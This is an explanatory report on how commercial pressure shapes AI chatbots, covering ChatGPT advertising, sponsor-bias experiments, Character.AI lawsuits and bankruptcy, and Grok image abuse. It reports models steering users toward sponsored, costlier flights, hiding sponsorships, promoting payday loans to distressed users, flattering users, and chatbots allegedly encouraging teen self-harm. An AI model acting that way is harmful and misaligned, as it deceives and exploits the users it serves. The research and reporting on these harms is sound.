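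The rule about sensitive subjects looks weaker. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare questions in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine. Only 5% of ChatGPT's healthcare ads were unrelated to the question. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because the questions were commercial and OpenAI may not count shopping for vitamins, for example, as a sensitive health matter. But a user who had read the rule might have expected far fewer ads.

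ChatGPT also showed ads more often to test accounts representing poorer areas. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, an account representing an area $50,000 poorer than another would have about 2.7 times the odds. The study found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. It could not explain the income gap, which may reflect advertisers' choices or differences in what the accounts asked about.

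#### What could happen if ads entered the answers

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 23 models to act as a travel company's booking assistant. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The models then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored, more expensive flight more than half the time.

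Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsor 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In a second test, the user asked for a particular airline. When the models suggested a sponsored alternative, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89%. Anthropic has the highest safety grade of any lab, and its model favoured the sponsor least often of the four, but it was no more open about the sponsorship.

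In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found an easy defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among ten open models and from 53% to zero among two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They found no such remedy in another test, where a user in financial distress asked for help and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. Wu and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.1 also recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

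Users might not notice ads placed inside a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that included personalised ads in its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, which only slightly reduced the quality of the answers.

The financial pressure to go further with advertising is growing. OpenAI announced on 31 August that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate, from a service with more than a billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That is at most about $1 a year per user, while a subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan pays $240 a year. OpenAI had expected "low billions" from ads in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026), so it was probably behind its own forecast. In October it introduced a larger visual ad format and more ways to measure sales (*Building advertising for the way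 people use AI*, 2026).

Anthropic, a rival that gets most of its revenue from businesses, tried to profit from this. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of ads, and it advertised the promise during the Super Bowl. A company with that source of revenue loses little by giving up ads, so the promise is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it depended on free users.

### Companion chatbots and young users

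Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or real characters. Its history shows what can happen when a product's success depends on how long people keep talking, though the company is not a frontier lab. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google hired them back and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

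The arrangement gave Google the people and the technology, while Character.AI kept the risks of a product Google had once thought unfit to release. Two months later, Megan Garcia sued both companies and the founders over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after sexualised conversations with one of the chatbots. Other families then sued, including that of a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

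The people who paid Character.AI had no obvious reason to complain about such conversations. A lonely teenager who talks for hours looks like a satisfied customer, and parents may not know about the conversations.

Character.AI added warnings and a separate model for teenagers in late 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would check ages and bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. The families' lawyers questioned how this would work and worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not admit liability or publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cost fell on Google.

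Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. They pointed out that the company's limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

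As part of its bankruptcy, the company also planned to auction its platform and users' chat histories on 1 December. The Oregon Department of Justice objected in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) that the plan did not require the buyer to protect the chats. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Creditors of a failed company mainly want the highest price, and the company's reputation is no longer worth much to them.

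OpenAI faces similar lawsuits over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to release the model ahead of a Google product, and that its valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

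### What came first, and how quickly products changed

| Case | First known outside pressure | Main change | Time from that pressure, or from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users' complaints | Withdrawal of the update | About five days from release |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Public outcry, soon followed by regulators | Limits on image tools | About two weeks |
| Teenagers using ChatGPT | The Raines' lawsuit | Parental controls, then age prediction | Five weeks, then about five months |
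| Teenagers using Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit | End of open-ended chats for minors | About a year |

Bad publicity worked fastest, but on the problem that was easiest to fix. OpenAI could return to a better version of GPT-4o and lose little, whereas Character.AI had to turn away part of its audience. Publicity also depends on people being able to see the problem. Anyone could post a screenshot of GPT-4o's ridiculous praise, but the public learned of Setzer's death eight months later, through a lawsuit.

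Lawsuits therefore produced much of the publicity as well as the threat of damages, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, after the Raines sued but before any court could rule. By then the FTC had also begun an inquiry into chatbots and children.

Regulation may have mattered more at Character.AI than the length of the delay suggests. The company announced its ban on 29 October 2025, about seven weeks after the FTC's inquiry began, 16 days after California passed a law on companion chatbots and a day after two US senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. A year of lawsuits had brought only partial changes. The most likely explanation is that the company expected a legal ban and preferred to announce its own, though avoiding the cost of more lawsuits was also a reason to do so.

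Competition had the least consistent effect. It gave Anthropic a reason to refuse ads and let Character.AI boast that its ban went further than its competitors' rules. But a teenager who loses access to one companion app can open another, so a company that acts alone gives up users without protecting all of them. If the Raines are right, competition also made GPT-4o less safe.

Google's stake in Character.AI's technology did not visibly speed up any of these changes. Google's name and wealth made it an obvious target for the families' lawyers, which gave it a financial reason to want a safer product. But it did not own the company, and no known document shows that it asked for limits on minors. Large technology firms that license a start-up's work and hire its staff may learn from the case to keep a greater distance from the product, which would protect the firms without helping users.

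### Who is served worst

Free users get weaker privacy terms and more advertising than paying users, and the poorest may see the most ads. But free users still benefit when a lab fixes a problem for everyone. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering update from both free and paid accounts because one embarrassing model threatened its whole business.

Paying for a product does little to protect users from harms they can't detect. A subscriber may like being flattered, and a traveller who trusts a recommendation never sees the cheaper flight. Nobody complains, so the lab loses no revenue and its investors have no reason to worry. Outside tests such as Wu and colleagues' are the main protection, if someone repeats them on the products people actually use.

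An AI product can harm people who don't use it, even when its users are satisfied. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised fake images of women and children without their consent. The victims had no subscriptions they could cancel in protest. On the social network X, the first restriction left the image tools available to paying subscribers, and tighter limits came only after several governments had intervened.

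Young users of free companion chatbots can belong to all of these groups at once. They bring in little money directly, they may mistake a harmful conversation for friendship, and their parents are outsiders to it. Minors held more than 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts whose chats Character.AI planned to auction.
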